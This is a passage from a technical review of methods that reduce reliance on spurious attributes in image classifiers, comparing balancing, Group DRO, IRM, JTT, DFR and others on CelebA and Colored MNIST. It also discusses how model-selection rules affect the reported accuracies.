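With these weights, the training loss becomes the plain mean of the G group losses. On CelebA, an image of a blond man gets a weight of 29.3, one of a blond woman 1.8, and all others about 0.6. Resampling serves the same purpose by drawing images from small groups more often. Subsampling discards images until all groups are the same size, which on CelebA leaves 1,387 images per group, or 3.4% of the training set in total.

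Class balancing needs no attribute labels because it weights images only by how rare their target class is. In CelebA, blond images get a weight of 3.4 and the others 0.6.

A simplified classifier shows what each choice does. It calculates how many times more probable the visible hair is if the person is blond than if not, then multiplies this ratio by the odds of being blond for the person's gender. In the training set, those odds are 0.32 for women and 0.02 for men. The table gives the ratio above which the classifier answers "blond".

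| Training method | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 3.1 | 48 |
| Class balancing | 0.55 | 8.4 |
| Domain-independent training | 12 | 12 |
| Group balancing | 1 | 1 |

Class balancing greatly lowers the threshold for classifying men as blond, but the threshold remains 15 times higher for men than for women. Group balancing removes this difference.

Domain-independent training removes it in another way. The network has one set of features but a separate last layer for each value of the attribute. With s(y, a, x) as the score that the layer for attribute value a gives to label y,

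training loss for image i: −ln [ e^s(yᵢ, aᵢ, xᵢ) / Σ_y e^s(y, aᵢ, xᵢ) ]

answer at test time: the y with the largest Σ_a s(y, a, x)

Each image trains only the last layer for its own gender, so gender is not a useful cue for either layer. Adding the two layers' scores at test time averages their thresholds on a logarithmic scale. The resulting threshold is the same for both genders, but it still reflects the rarity of blond hair, so the method may miss blond people of either gender.

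This simplified view also explains why class balancing helps on CelebA but not on Colored MNIST. Park and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy on CelebA of 83.3% for Balanced Softmax, which corrects for class size in the loss, and 62.6% for ERM. On their Colored MNIST, where the two classes are nearly equal in size, the figures are 33.3% and 30.9%.

By the same argument, they misdescribe another baseline, reweighting, when they present it as a correction for class size and list it among the methods that use no attribute labels. It reaches 73.4% on the same Colored MNIST, where class weights would change almost nothing, so its weights must have depended on the groups.

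Balancing is less effective in large networks because they can fit every training image, whatever its weight. Once the loss on an image is close to zero, multiplying it by 29 has little effect. Liu and colleagues therefore note that such methods need early stopping or strong regularization, which keeps the network's weights small.

### Group DRO

Group DRO replaces the mean over groups with the maximum:

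min_θ max_g (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓᵢ

The maximum jumps from one group to another during training, so Sagawa and colleagues use a smoother equivalent in which each group has a weight β_g and the weights add up to 1. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, set out the algorithm in this form:

1. Pick a group g at random, then an image from that group.
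2. Compute the loss ℓ on the image and multiply β_g by e^(ηℓ), where η is a small step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Update the network with the gradient of ℓ multiplied by β_g.

Suppose η is 0.01, a common default, and one of four groups has a loss of 1.0 while the others stay at 0.1. After 100 updates of every group, the worst group's weight has grown from 25% to 45%, and after 500 it is 97%. With η = 0 the weights never change and the algorithm is ordinary group balancing.

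Sagawa and colleagues also add a term C/√n_g to each group's loss, because a low training loss is a less reliable sign of low loss on new images when the group is small. With C = 3, this adds 0.08 to the loss for blond men but only 0.01 for non-blond women.

Group DRO guards against changes in the proportions of the groups, but not against changes within a group. Jo and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing blond men with glasses from the training set and blond men without glasses from the test set. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8% on this split, compared with 89.3% on the ordinary one. Their extension of group DRO minimizes the loss after shifting each image's features in the most harmful direction, with larger shifts for smaller groups. Its worst-group accuracy was 72.1% on the altered split and 90.4% on the ordinary one.

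### Changing the features

Balancing and Group DRO do not try to remove the attribute from the features. Methods that try to remove it also need attribute labels for training. Li and colleagues divide these methods by whether they estimate I(Z;A) explicitly or reduce it indirectly.

LNL, the method of Kim and colleagues, trains a second network to predict the attribute from the features. If q(a|z) is the probability that this network gives to attribute value a, L_A its loss and L_Y the loss on the target, then

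attribute predictor: minimize L_A

features and classifier: minimize L_Y + λ · E[ln q(a|z)] − μ · L_A

In the middle term, a is drawn from q itself. The term is smallest when the predictor gives every attribute value the same probability. The last term rewards features on which the predictor fails, but it would not be enough alone, because features on which a predictor is always wrong still reveal the attribute to anyone who reverses its answers.

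BackMI adds an estimate of I(Z;A) to the loss. It alternates between training MINE's critic network and training the classifier to minimize L_Y + λ · I(Z;A), so MINE's errors affect training as well as evaluation. CSAD learns one set of features for predicting the target and another for predicting the attribute, and minimizes the mutual information between them.

EnD and bias-contrastive learning work with pairs of images instead. EnD adds two terms to the usual loss. One pushes the features of images with the same attribute toward right angles, and the other pulls together images that share the target but differ in the attribute. Bias-contrastive learning builds its main term from the second kind of pair. For image i with features zᵢ, let Pᵢ be the images in the batch with the same target and a different attribute:

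Lᵢ = −(1/|Pᵢ|) Σ_{p in Pᵢ} ln [ e^(zᵢ·z_p/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} e^(zᵢ·z_k/τ) ]

The constant τ sets how sharply the loss concentrates on the most similar images. On CelebA, pairs of a blond woman and a blond man are scarce. A random batch of 128 images contains one blond man on average, and about a third of such batches contain none, which leaves their blond women without a partner. The loss therefore has little effect unless batches are balanced by group.

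SCER, a recent method by Park and colleagues, extends Group DRO. It computes the mean features of each group and takes the difference between groups that share a target but differ in the attribute as the spurious direction. It then penalizes last-layer weights that point in this direction and rewards weights that point along the difference between the target classes.

Other methods change the training data instead of the loss. Li and colleagues describe several that use an image generator to copy training images with the attribute flipped, which adds the missing exceptions to the bias. These methods' success depends on whether the generator can change gender without also changing hair.

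### Environments instead of attribute labels

IRM does not need to know the attribute of any image, only which training environment the image came from. Its usual form multiplies the classifier's output f(x) by a constant w and asks whether some value other than w = 1 would lower the loss R_e in environment e:

minimize Σ_e [ R_e(f) + λ · (dR_e(w·f)/dw at w = 1)² ]

One can work out the penalty by hand for the two-environment Colored MNIST of Arjovsky and colleagues. A color-only classifier fitted to the pooled data is 85% confident, which is too high for the environment where color agrees with the label 80% of the time and too low for the one where it agrees 90% of the time. Its derivatives in the two environments are 0.087 and −0.087, and their squares add up to a penalty of 0.015. A shape-only classifier is 75% confident and right 75% of the time in both environments, so its penalty is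 zero.

Without the penalty, the color-only classifier has a lower total loss (0.85) than the shape-only classifier (1.12). The shape-only classifier has the lower total loss only when the penalty weight λ exceeds about 19. Park and colleagues searched values of λ from 0.1 to 100,000, and at small values in that range IRM differs little from ERM.

Their IRM averaged 54.8% on the two-environment test, with a standard deviation of 8.3 points, well below the 66.9% that Arjovsky and colleagues had obtained. EIIL, which infers the environments instead of being given them, reached 58.5% with IRM and 68.2% with Group DRO.

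We can learn little about IRM from its results on the more common single-environment tests. Park and colleagues treat the attribute values as domains there, so the environments were presumably the two colors or the two genders. A classifier that combines shape and color optimally already has the right confidence on both the red and the green images, so its IRM penalty is zero and does not push it toward shape. Consistent with this, IRM's worst-group accuracy was close to ERM's on CelebA (63.0% against 62.6%) and no better on Colored MNIST (25.0% against 30.9%).

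### Learning from a network's mistakes

Methods that train without attribute labels need another way to identify images that go against the bias. Most use the errors of a network that has learned the bias.

Learning from Failure (LfF), from Nam and colleagues, trains two networks side by side. The first is deliberately biased through a generalized cross-entropy loss, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label:

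ℓ = (1 − p^q) / q

Its gradient is that of the usual loss multiplied by p^q, so images that the network already gets right have more influence. At the common setting q = 0.7, an image with p = 0.9 counts 0.93 and one with p = 0.05 counts 0.12. The second network is trained with the weight

W = ℓ_B / (ℓ_B + ℓ_D)

where ℓ_B and ℓ_D are the usual losses of the biased and the second network. If the second network gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, an image on which the biased network has p = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.13, and one with p = 0.05 gets 0.81.

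Bias correction can go too far. On Park and colleagues' version of Colored MNIST, LfF averaged 74.0%, about as good as a classifier that ignores color, but its worst-group accuracy was 4.1%. Color disagrees with the label in 90% of test images, so each of the two conflicting groups makes up about 45% of the test set. If one of those had been the worst group, the average could not have exceeded 57%. The worst group must therefore be one where color follows the training rule, which means that LfF had learned to use color in reverse.

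JTT does the two steps one after the other. Its second network trains on all the images, with those the first network got wrong, the error set E, repeated λ_up times. The first network is stopped early because a network trained for long enough makes no training errors, which would leave E empty. On CelebA, E contained 94.7% of the blond men, who made up about 9% of it, ten times their share of the training set. But by the counts Liu and colleagues give, about three quarters of E were blond women, who follow the bias. So on CelebA, JTT balances the classes at least as much as it finds exceptions to the bias.

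Two experiments on Waterbirds support reading JTT as a form of balancing. Replacing each image in the error set with a random one from the same group hardly changed worst-group accuracy (86.0% instead of 86.7%). Removing the waterbirds on water from the set, which follow the bias but belong to the rarer class, lowered it to 80.7%.

Errors are a poor guide when labels are wrong, since a mislabeled image also looks like an exception. POTER (Jo et al., 2026) instead builds a reference set from the labeled validation images, mostly from the conflicting groups. Within each class, it calculates how far each training image's features would have to move to match the reference set and gives more weight to images that fit it better. The mean weights on CelebA were 12.7 for blond men, 2.4 for blond women, 0.9 for non-blond women and 0.35 for non-blond men. Group balancing would have given blond men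 more than twice the weight that POTER did.

### Retraining the last layer

DFR, Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer retraining method, uses attribute labels only after the main training. It randomly drops held-out images until all groups are the same size, fits a new last layer with a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero, and averages the results over several such random subsets.

CelebA's validation set allows 182 images per group, or 728 in all, while a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features. The penalty and the averaging are essential because there are more weights than images.

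DFR's new layer has to be fitted on images the network hasn't seen. On CelebA, DFR fitted on training images has a worst-group accuracy of 80.7% in the 2026 paper by Jo and colleagues, while Park and colleagues list 90.4% for DFR fitted on held-out images. The training set has more than seven times as many blond men as the held-out set, but the network has already memorized their photographs, so their features differ from those of blond men it has never seen.

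### Baselines that every test needs

The first baseline is ERM with the same network, pretraining, number of epochs and search budget as the new method. Garg and colleagues report a CelebA worst-group accuracy as low as 40.3% for ERM, while Park and colleagues list 62.6%. Much of this difference comes from the choice of settings. A method that reaches 60% would be almost 20 points above the first figure but below the second.

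The second baseline is balancing, by class and by group. *Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive Worst-Group Accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2022) showed that balancing performs about as well as far more elaborate methods. Recent figures from Park and colleagues are consistent with this, at 89.7% for reweighting on CelebA and 89.0% for Group DRO. Comparing a complicated method with group balancing also shows whether the method gains anything from attribute labels beyond the group sizes.

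The third baseline is a model that cannot see the attribute, such as the network trained on uncolored digits for Colored MNIST. CelebA has no equivalent, because cues to gender are spread over the whole face, and even a crop of the hair gives a cue through its length. Training only on women comes closest, because gender is then the same in every training image and cannot serve as a shortcut. But the network has to recognize blond hair on men without having seen any men in training.

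A new method should also be tested with its own special term switched off. JTT with λ_up = 1 is ERM, and SCER without its two extra terms is Group DRO. For the second comparison, Park and colleagues report a rise from 89.0% to 91.4% on CelebA. But the 89.0% matches, down to its standard deviation, the Group DRO score they copied from an earlier benchmark, so part of the rise could come from different code or settings. When they adopted the setup of another paper, in which Group DRO with early stopping had reached 90.6%, SCER led by 1.3 points, a difference of two or three test images of blond men.

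### Reference scores under moderate bias

The next table gives worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy, in percent, for the two standard tests at ordinary bias strength:

- CelebA has the official split, blond hair as the target and gender as the attribute, with H(Y|A) = 0.36.
- Colored MNIST has two classes, 25% flipped labels and a single training set of 30,000 images, in which color agrees with the label 80% of the time (H(Y|A) = 0.50). Colors are balanced in the 10,000 validation images and agree with the label 10% of the time in the 20,000 test images.

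The second column states which images need attribute labels. "Training" means training and validation images.

| Method | Attribute labels | CelebA, Park and colleagues | CelebA, Jo and colleagues (2026) | CelebA, Garg and colleagues | Colored MNIST, Park and colleagues | Colored MNIST, Jo and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 62.6 / 95.1 | 47.7 / 94.9 | 40.3 / 95.7 | 30.9 / 38.2 | 3.4 / 12.9 |
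| Balanced Softmax | None | 83.3 / 91.9 | – | – | 33.3 / 40.1 | – |
| GEORGE | None | – | – | 53.7 / 94.6 | – | – |
| ExMap | None | – | – | 84.4 / 91.8 | – | – |
| NCT | None | – | – | 86.1 / 88.4 | – | – |
| LfF | Validation | 53.0 / 81.1 | – | – | 4.1 / 74.0 | – |
| JTT | Validation | 70.0 / 90.4 | 81.5 / 88.1 | 81.1 / 88.0 | 65.2 / 69.1 | 67.3 / 76.4 |
| SSA | Validation | – | 89.8 / 92.8 | – | – | 71.1 / 75.0 |
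| POTER | Validation | – | 90.4 / 91.2 | – | – | 72.5 / 73.6 |
| DFR, held-out images | Validation | 90.4 / 91.9 | – | 86.9 / 91.1 | 67.3 / 68.4 | – |
| DFR, training images | Training | – | 80.7 / 90.6 | – | – | 59.8 / 62.1 |
| IRM | Training | 63.0 / 94.7 | – | – | 25.0 / 51.6 | – |
| Resampling | Training | 87.4 / 92.0 | – | – | 72.2 / 73.7 | – |
| Reweighting | Training | 89.7 / 91.9 | – | – | 73.4 / 74.1 | – |
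| Group DRO | Training | 89.0 / 91.4 | 89.3 / 92.6 | 89.3 / 92.8 | 73.1 / 73.5 | 73.1 / 74.8 |
| LISA | Training | 86.3 / 92.6 | 89.3 / 92.4 | – | 73.2 / 73.8 | 73.3 / 74.0 |
| PDE | Training | 91.0 / 92.4 | 91.0 / 92.0 | – | 72.9 / 76.6 | 72.6 / 73.0 |
| SCER | Training | 91.4 / 92.7 | – | – | 73.6 / 74.1 | – |

GEORGE infers the groups by clustering a network's features, and ExMap does so by clustering heat maps of the image regions the network relied on. Garg and colleagues' NCT sends the training images that it misclassifies to separate branches of the network. LISA blends pairs of images that share either the target or the attribute. PDE starts training on a balanced subset and gradually adds the other images.

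Attribute labels for the training images now add little on CelebA. The best score with them is 91.4%, and the best with validation labels alone is 90.4%, a difference of two images of blond men. Using no attribute labels at all lowers accuracy more, by about five points. That drop does not appear in the columns by Park and colleagues, because they chose the settings of every method, even ERM and Balanced Softmax, by worst-group accuracy on labeled validation images.

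On Colored MNIST, every method that balances the groups during training scores between 72% and 74%. The gray-image network of Arjovsky and colleagues scored 73.0% on a similar test, so these methods have little or no room to improve. The two smallest test groups have about 1,000 images each, so the 95% confidence interval for accuracy on either group is ±2.8 points, and the order of the leading methods is noise. When the agreement between color and label rises to 90%, reweighting still scores 72.8% and Group DRO 72.7%, but ERM falls to 7.8%.

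DFR is about six points behind Group DRO on Colored MNIST, although the two methods perform equally well on CelebA. DFR uses features learned by ERM, and these may encode shape less well when a quarter of the labels are wrong and color is the stronger cue.

Agreement between columns is weaker evidence than it seems, because papers copy each other's baselines. Park and colleagues took most of their CelebA scores from a 2023 benchmark. Garg and colleagues took every score in their column except NCT's from earlier papers, including the JTT figures that Liu and colleagues published in 2021. The two papers by Jo and colleagues report the same baseline figures, so the second does not confirm the first. Rerunning a method can change its score a great deal. Liu and colleagues measured 77.2% for LfF on CelebA's worst group in 2021, while the table lists 53.0%.

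Average accuracies also need careful reading. The 2025 paper by Jo and colleagues defines average accuracy using the group proportions of the training set. By that definition, a network that predicts from color would score around 80% on Colored MNIST. The paper lists 12.9% for ERM, so that figure must use the proportions of the reversed test set.

The table omits LNL, BackMI, CSAD, EnD, domain-independent training and bias-contrastive learning because none of the three papers includes them. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on the ten-digit Colored MNIST with noisy mean colors. For color variances of 0.02 and above, Li and colleagues found that every bias-removal method they tried clearly beat ERM over 15 training runs. They did not compare those methods with group balancing there, which would be hard because the colors vary continuously and have to be sorted into bins to form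 groups. Anyone who proposes a new penalty of this kind has to run it and the balancing baselines on the same data.

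## Tuning and model selection

On CelebA, changing the training settings can shift ERM's worst-group accuracy by 20 points. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, fine-tuned a ResNet-50 under eight combinations of learning rate (the size of each update to the weights) and weight decay (how strongly training pulls the weights toward zero). Only two of the eight gave ERM a worst-group accuracy above 60%, and the best reached 72.8%. Comparing a new method with an untuned ERM baseline can therefore make the method look better than it is.

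The stopping time matters too. The best ERM network came from epoch 13 of 20, when its loss was about 0.4 both on images that follow the shortcut and on images that break it. Puli and colleagues think that a large learning rate and weight decay keep the network from growing very confident. They also tried training losses that penalize overconfidence directly. Networks trained with these losses exceeded 70% under all eight combinations, although they used gender labels each time to tune the losses' extra settings. The best ERM setting's 72.8% is the mean of two runs with a standard deviation of 9.4 points, so the runs differed by at least 13 points.

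### Three selection rules on Colored MNIST

To choose among trained models, a researcher needs validation images, and the choice of images amounts to a guess about the test. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared three selection rules:

- **Training environments:** hold back a fifth of the images from each training environment and choose the model with the highest accuracy on them.
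- **Leave one environment out:** train with the same settings several times, omitting a different training environment each time. Choose the settings with the best average accuracy on the omitted environments, then retrain on all of them.
- **Test environment, or "oracle":** choose the model with the highest accuracy on held-back images from the test environment.

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" tested 20 random hyperparameter combinations for each algorithm and test environment, and repeated the whole study three times with new random choices. Under the oracle rule, it used only the final checkpoint of each network, which ruled out early stopping.

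The experiments used the two-label Colored MNIST of Arjovsky and colleagues, which has three environments where color agrees with the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time. Each environment served once as the test set while the other two supplied the training images. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Selection rule | Algorithm | Test on 90% | Test on 80% | Test on 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
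| Training environments | ERM | 72.7 | 73.2 | 10.0 | 52.0 |
| Training environments | IRM | 72.0 | 73.2 | 10.1 | 51.8 |
| Leave one out | ERM | 46.0 | 46.6 | 10.0 | 34.2 |
| Leave one out | IRM | 49.3 | 49.5 | 10.0 | 36.3 |
| Test environment | ERM | 72.3 | 73.1 | 30.0 | 58.5 |
| Test environment | IRM | 72.7 | 72.8 | 65.2 | 70.2 |

The column for the 10% environment is the usual reversed-color test. With selection on the training environments, ERM and IRM both score about 10% there, as a color-only classifier would. Color is a stronger cue than shape in the held-back images, just as in the training images, so this rule favors models that use color. The 20 random combinations evidently included settings under which IRM learns shape, because the oracle rule chose them and selection on the training environments did not. IRM's lead over ERM on this test is 0.1 points with selection on the training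 environments and 35.2 points with the oracle rule.

Leaving one environment out fails in a different way when the reversed environment is one of the two training environments. A network trained on a single environment learns that environment's color rule, which is right only 10% or 20% of the time in the other environment. A network that has learned nothing scores 50%, so it is selected instead. The scores between 46% and 50% fit this explanation.

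The averages hide most of this. ERM's 52.0%, which looks like guessing, is the mean of two scores near 73% on the ordinary environments and one of 10% on the reversed environment. When the test environment is an ordinary one, the training data include the reversed environment. Color then agrees with the label only about half the time in the pooled images, so ERM learns shape without a bias-removal method. A paper that reports only the average on this dataset omits the score on the reversed environment, which is the one that matters.

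In this experiment, IRM came near the 66.9% reported by Arjovsky and colleagues only when reversed images guided the tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept oracle selection as a valid way to benchmark. They ask the designers of a method to specify how to choose its settings, and they ask researchers who select on test images to say so and to limit their access to them. In the conference version of their paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) report that they tried limiting access by using a smaller oracle set instead of checking it less often, but the variance was unacceptably high.

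A researcher who narrows the hyperparameter search range after seeing test scores has used the test set for selection, even if they use only the training environments to choose the final values within that range.

### Gender labels in the CelebA validation set

Methods that train without gender labels, such as JTT, usually still use them to choose the settings with the highest worst-group validation accuracy. Puli and colleagues measured the effect of this by tuning each method twice, once by worst-group accuracy and once by class-balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on blond and non-blond images. The table gives worst-group test accuracy over two runs.

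| Method | Chosen with gender labels | Chosen without gender labels |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.8 ± 9.4 | 57.5 ± 5.8 |
| JTT | 75.2 ± 4.6 | 53.3 ± 3.3 |
| Correct-N-Contrast | 81.1 ± 0.6 | 67.8 ± 0.6 |
| Overconfidence penalty (marg-log) | 82.8 ± 1.1 | 74.2 ± 1.4 |
| Overconfidence penalty (σ-stitch) | 81.1 ± 2.2 | 76.7 ± 0.6 |

Without the labels, JTT loses 22 points and drops from slightly above ERM to slightly below it. So its advantage over ERM in this experiment depended on labels that its training step does not use.

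In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for a substitute that needs only the hair labels. They trained more than 10,000 models for their benchmark, SubpopBench, which covers 20 algorithms and 12 datasets. In one experiment, they tracked each model through training to measure how much worst-group test accuracy a stopping rule loses compared with stopping at the best point. The table gives this loss in percentage points, on CelebA and on average over six datasets.

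| Stop at the highest validation value of | CelebA | Six datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| Class-balanced accuracy | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| Worst-class F1 score | 13.4 | 5.1 |
| Overall accuracy | 18.6 | 15.0 |

Worst-class accuracy is the lower of the accuracies on blond and on non-blond images. It was the best substitute on average, and on CelebA, selecting models by it recovered nearly three quarters of the loss from selecting by overall accuracy. But the remaining loss of 5.0 points has a standard deviation of 6.3 across models, so the rule can fail badly for a particular model.

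The rule works on CelebA for the same reason as class balancing. It favors networks that predict "blond" more readily, which raises accuracy on blond men as well as blond women. The score contains little direct information about the men, because they make up only 6% of the blond validation images. Raising accuracy on them from 40% to 90% would raise accuracy on the blond class by three points.

Like class balancing, worst-class accuracy should not help on the two-label Colored MNIST, because color beats shape in both classes of the training environments.

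### Two validation images per rare group

CelebA's official validation set has 182 blond men. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, which Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender published in April 2026, shows what happens when a validation set has only two. They wanted to imitate fields such as medical imaging, where data are scarce and the validation images have the same bias as the training set. Most of their training sets had 800 images, with 8 in each rare group, and most of their validation sets had 200, with 2 in each rare group.

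They built two versions of the blond-hair task from CelebA, both with equal numbers of blond and non-blond people:

| Group | Symmetric version | Asymmetric version |
|---|---|---|
| Women, not blond | 1% | 25% |
| Men, not blond | 49% | 25% |
| Women, blond | 49% | 49% |
| Men, blond | 1% | 1% |
| H(Y\|A) in nats | 0.10 | 0.52 |

Read literally, the written description of the symmetric version reverses the genders, making men the majority of the blond people, but the results rule this out. The test set has 20,260 images, and its smallest group, blond men, has 165. Every worst-group score for the two versions equals a whole number of images out of 165, so blond men were always the worst group. That would be very odd if they had made up almost half of the training set.

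Delzer and Bender trained a ResNet-18 from random weights with ERM and then tried to repair it with five methods:

- **DFR** refitted the last layer on 32 training images, eight from each group.
- **Group DRO** continued training the whole network.
- **P-ClArC** estimates a direction in the network's features that corresponds to gender and projects it out.
- **RR-ClArC** uses the same kind of direction but penalizes the network for responding to it.
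- **CFKD** alters each image until the network changes its answer, asks a teacher whether the hair color really changed, and adds the images where it didn't to the training set.

They chose the settings and stopping times of the first four methods by unbiased validation accuracy, using the true gender labels. They had also tried to infer these labels with SpRAy, which clusters heat maps of the image regions that a network relied on. On the blond-hair task, the images often clustered by background color instead of gender, and SpRAy produced no usable labels.

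The table gives unbiased accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy on the test images.

| Method | Symmetric version | Asymmetric version |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, no repair | 72.7 / 38.2 | 76.2 / 40.6 |
| DFR | 73.1 / 35.8 | 76.9 / 41.8 |
| Group DRO | 73.0 / 39.4 | 77.2 / 43.0 |
| P-ClArC | 74.4 / 38.8 | 77.1 / 55.8 |
| RR-ClArC | 74.5 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 |
| CFKD | 79.1 / 52.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |

DFR and Group DRO, which reach about 90% on the worst group of the full dataset, hardly improved on ERM here. The network already correctly classified all 32 images that DFR used, so the loss was close to zero and the last layer barely changed. CFKD had the highest unbiased accuracy on six of the study's nine datasets, which also included tissue images and a synthetic task with colored squares. It needs no gender labels, but its teacher was a network trained on data with equal groups. The other methods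 had no such teacher, so the comparison doesn't measure the quality of CFKD's repair step alone.

The validation scores were a poor guide to these results. With two images in a group, that group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. One image therefore changes unbiased accuracy by 12.5 points, and no repair in the table gained more than 11. On the asymmetric version, P-ClArC did best on the test images with the projection after the sixth layer, but validation accuracy was highest with it after the first, so the selection rule chose a worse model. On a dataset of ovarian follicles, the chosen P-ClArC model scored 76.6%, while an otherwise identical one with a different estimate of the direction would have scored 81.1%.

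Luck can easily decide the choice when it depends on two validation photographs of blond men. A classifier that recognizes 40% of blond men gets both photographs right 16% of the time. Among 20 such classifiers with independent errors, the probability that at least one gets both right is 97%. A classifier that recognizes 80% of blond men misses at least one of the two 36% of the time.

The more settings a search tries, the more likely one is to score well by chance. P-ClArC had at least 52 combinations to choose from, counting only layers, target classes and types of direction, whereas Group DRO had five values of weight decay. Delzer and Bender suggest that the smaller search is partly why Group DRO's results were more consistent. They conclude that having so few minority images in the validation set makes model selection unreliable, and call for selection scores that are less sensitive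 to this scarcity. Their evidence comes from one architecture and one starting network per dataset, so the ranking of the methods is less certain than the finding about validation.

### When the validation set has no counterexamples

On a validation set drawn the same way as TrainEx, classifiers that predict from gender and classifiers that predict from hair color both score 100% in overall, worst-class and worst-group accuracy. Such a set can reveal that a network failed to train, but not which rule it learned. The official validation set can reveal the rule, but using it for selection gives the method counterexamples that the training set lacks.

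Four honest choices remain:

- **Fix the settings in advance.** The researcher takes them from earlier work, or from a validation set with the same bias as the training set, and reports the results for the whole grid of settings. This may understate what a method could do.
- **Tune on another dataset that has counterexamples.** Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention a similar proposal, and in their first version they note that its validity depends on how closely the datasets are related.
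- **Use a teacher.** Delzer and Bender chose CFKD's stopping time by the share of altered images in which the teacher agreed that the label had changed. This needs no counterexamples in the validation set, but it does need a teacher who knows the right rule.
- **Select on counterexamples and say so.** The fair baseline is then an ERM network whose last layer has been refitted on the same images. If 182 labeled blond men are available for choosing a model, they are also available for training one.

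A paper should state which of these it used, how many validation images each group had, and which labels the selection required. It should also give the range searched for every setting, the number of trials per method, and whether anyone changed the ranges after seeing test results.

For a new experiment, a workable procedure is:

1. Write down the selection score, the validation images and the search ranges before training.
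2. Count the validation images in each group. With 100 images, the standard error of a group's accuracy can reach five points, so smaller differences between settings mean little.
3. Give ERM and every other method the same number of trials, and include learning rate, weight decay and stopping time in each search. Yang and colleagues used 16 trials and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz 20.
4. Retrain the chosen settings with new seeds and run the test images once.
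5. Repeat the selection with a rule that needs fewer labels, such as worst-class accuracy, and print both sets of results.
6. If the budget allows, repeat the whole search with new random settings, because a standard deviation over seeds leaves out the luck of the search.

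## Results when the training bias is extreme

Most published scores on Colored MNIST and CelebA are for models trained on data that contains exceptions to the bias. Li and colleagues removed these exceptions from both datasets step by step and recorded when bias-removal methods stopped beating ERM.

### Breaking points on Colored MNIST

The experiments used the noisy mean colors of Kim and colleagues. Earlier papers had used variances of 0.02 to 0.05 without justifying that range, and the experiments added variances from 0 to 0.02 in steps of 0.001. At each variance, ERM and every bias-removal method were trained 15 times on LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. Each method's settings came from its original paper, so the methods were not tuned for the stronger biases.

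The methods clearly outperformed ERM at variances of 0.02 and above, but their lead shrank quickly at lower variances. At zero variance, every method scored close to the 10% expected from guessing.

A method's breaking point is the largest color variance, and so the weakest bias, at which it no longer does significantly better than ERM. Li and colleagues looked for it with a one-sided two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every accuracy x, this test compares the share of the method's runs that scored x or less with the same share for ERM. The test statistic is the largest difference between the two shares. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the method and ERM were equally good.

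The last column of the table illustrates how strong the bias is at each breaking point. It shows how often someone who sees only the color would confuse the digits 1 and 3, which Kim and colleagues gave similar blue-greens.

| Method | Breaking point (variance) | p-value there | p-value one step higher | Errors between 1 and 3 from color alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.723 | 0.6% |
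| BackMI | 0.007 | 0.036 | 0.540 | 9% |
| LNL | 0.009 | 0.045 | 0.436 | 12% |
| EnD | 0.012 | 0.040 | 0.999 | 15% |

A lower breaking point is better. EnD stops helping when color alone would still misidentify about one in seven of these digits, while CSAD keeps helping until color identifies them almost perfectly. LNL and EnD perform alike under moderate bias, so tests at color variances of 0.02 and above would not have shown the difference between them.

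A breaking point is defined by whether a method is significantly better than ERM, but Li and colleagues describe the null hypothesis as the method being better, so a small p-value would be evidence against that. Taken literally, this makes a breaking point the largest variance at which the method is significantly worse than ERM. All 34 p-values for variances at or below the four breaking points are under 0.05, whereas methods that only matched ERM would produce such a value about one time in twenty.

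The published p-values are also a problem. The one-sided test on two sets of 15 runs can give only 16 different p-values, and only two of them, 0.013 and 0.038, lie between 0.01 and 0.05. The published values include 0.025, 0.032 and 0.048, so the test must have used something other than 15 accuracies for each side. Still, the p-values jump from about 0.04 to 0.4 or more within one step, which suggests that the breaking points are roughly right. Anyone who repeats the experiment should take "no better than ERM" as the null hypothesis and publish the accuracy of every run. They should also report the size of the lead over ERM, because a test with more runs detects smaller leads, which moves the breaking point toward zero.

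### CelebA with no exceptions

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 five times with each method on TrainEx, the CelebA training set in which every woman is blond and no man is. The first two score columns below are theirs. The third is calculated from them, because unbiased accuracy is the mean of the other two scores.

| Method | Unbiased accuracy | Bias-conflicting accuracy | Implied accuracy on aligned images |
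|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.1% | 33.9% | 98.3% |
| Domain-independent training | 66.8% | 33.9% | 99.7% |
| EnD | 66.5% | 31.3% | 101.7% |
| Bias-contrastive learning | 65.3% | 33.4% | 97.2% |
| LNL | 64.8% | 29.7% | 99.9% |
| LfF | 64.4% | 30.5% | 98.4% |
| CSAD | 63.2% | 29.1% | 97.4% |

None of the six methods helped on CelebA. The best, domain-independent training, beat ERM on the conflicting images by 0.05 points, a difference of less than one image. CSAD, which kept working at stronger bias than the other methods on Colored MNIST, ranked last.

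EnD's two scores cannot both be right for the test sets described. A classifier that gets 31.3% of the conflicting images right can reach at most 65.7% unbiased accuracy, even if it gets every aligned image right. The scores may come from different runs or different samples of test images. The error is too small to change the conclusion, but it shows that one-point differences in this table mean little.

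ERM's 33.9% is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the network relies mostly on gender. It is also well above the 0% that a classifier using only gender would get, so the network must have learned something about hair even though it saw no exceptions in training.

### From TrainEx to the original training set

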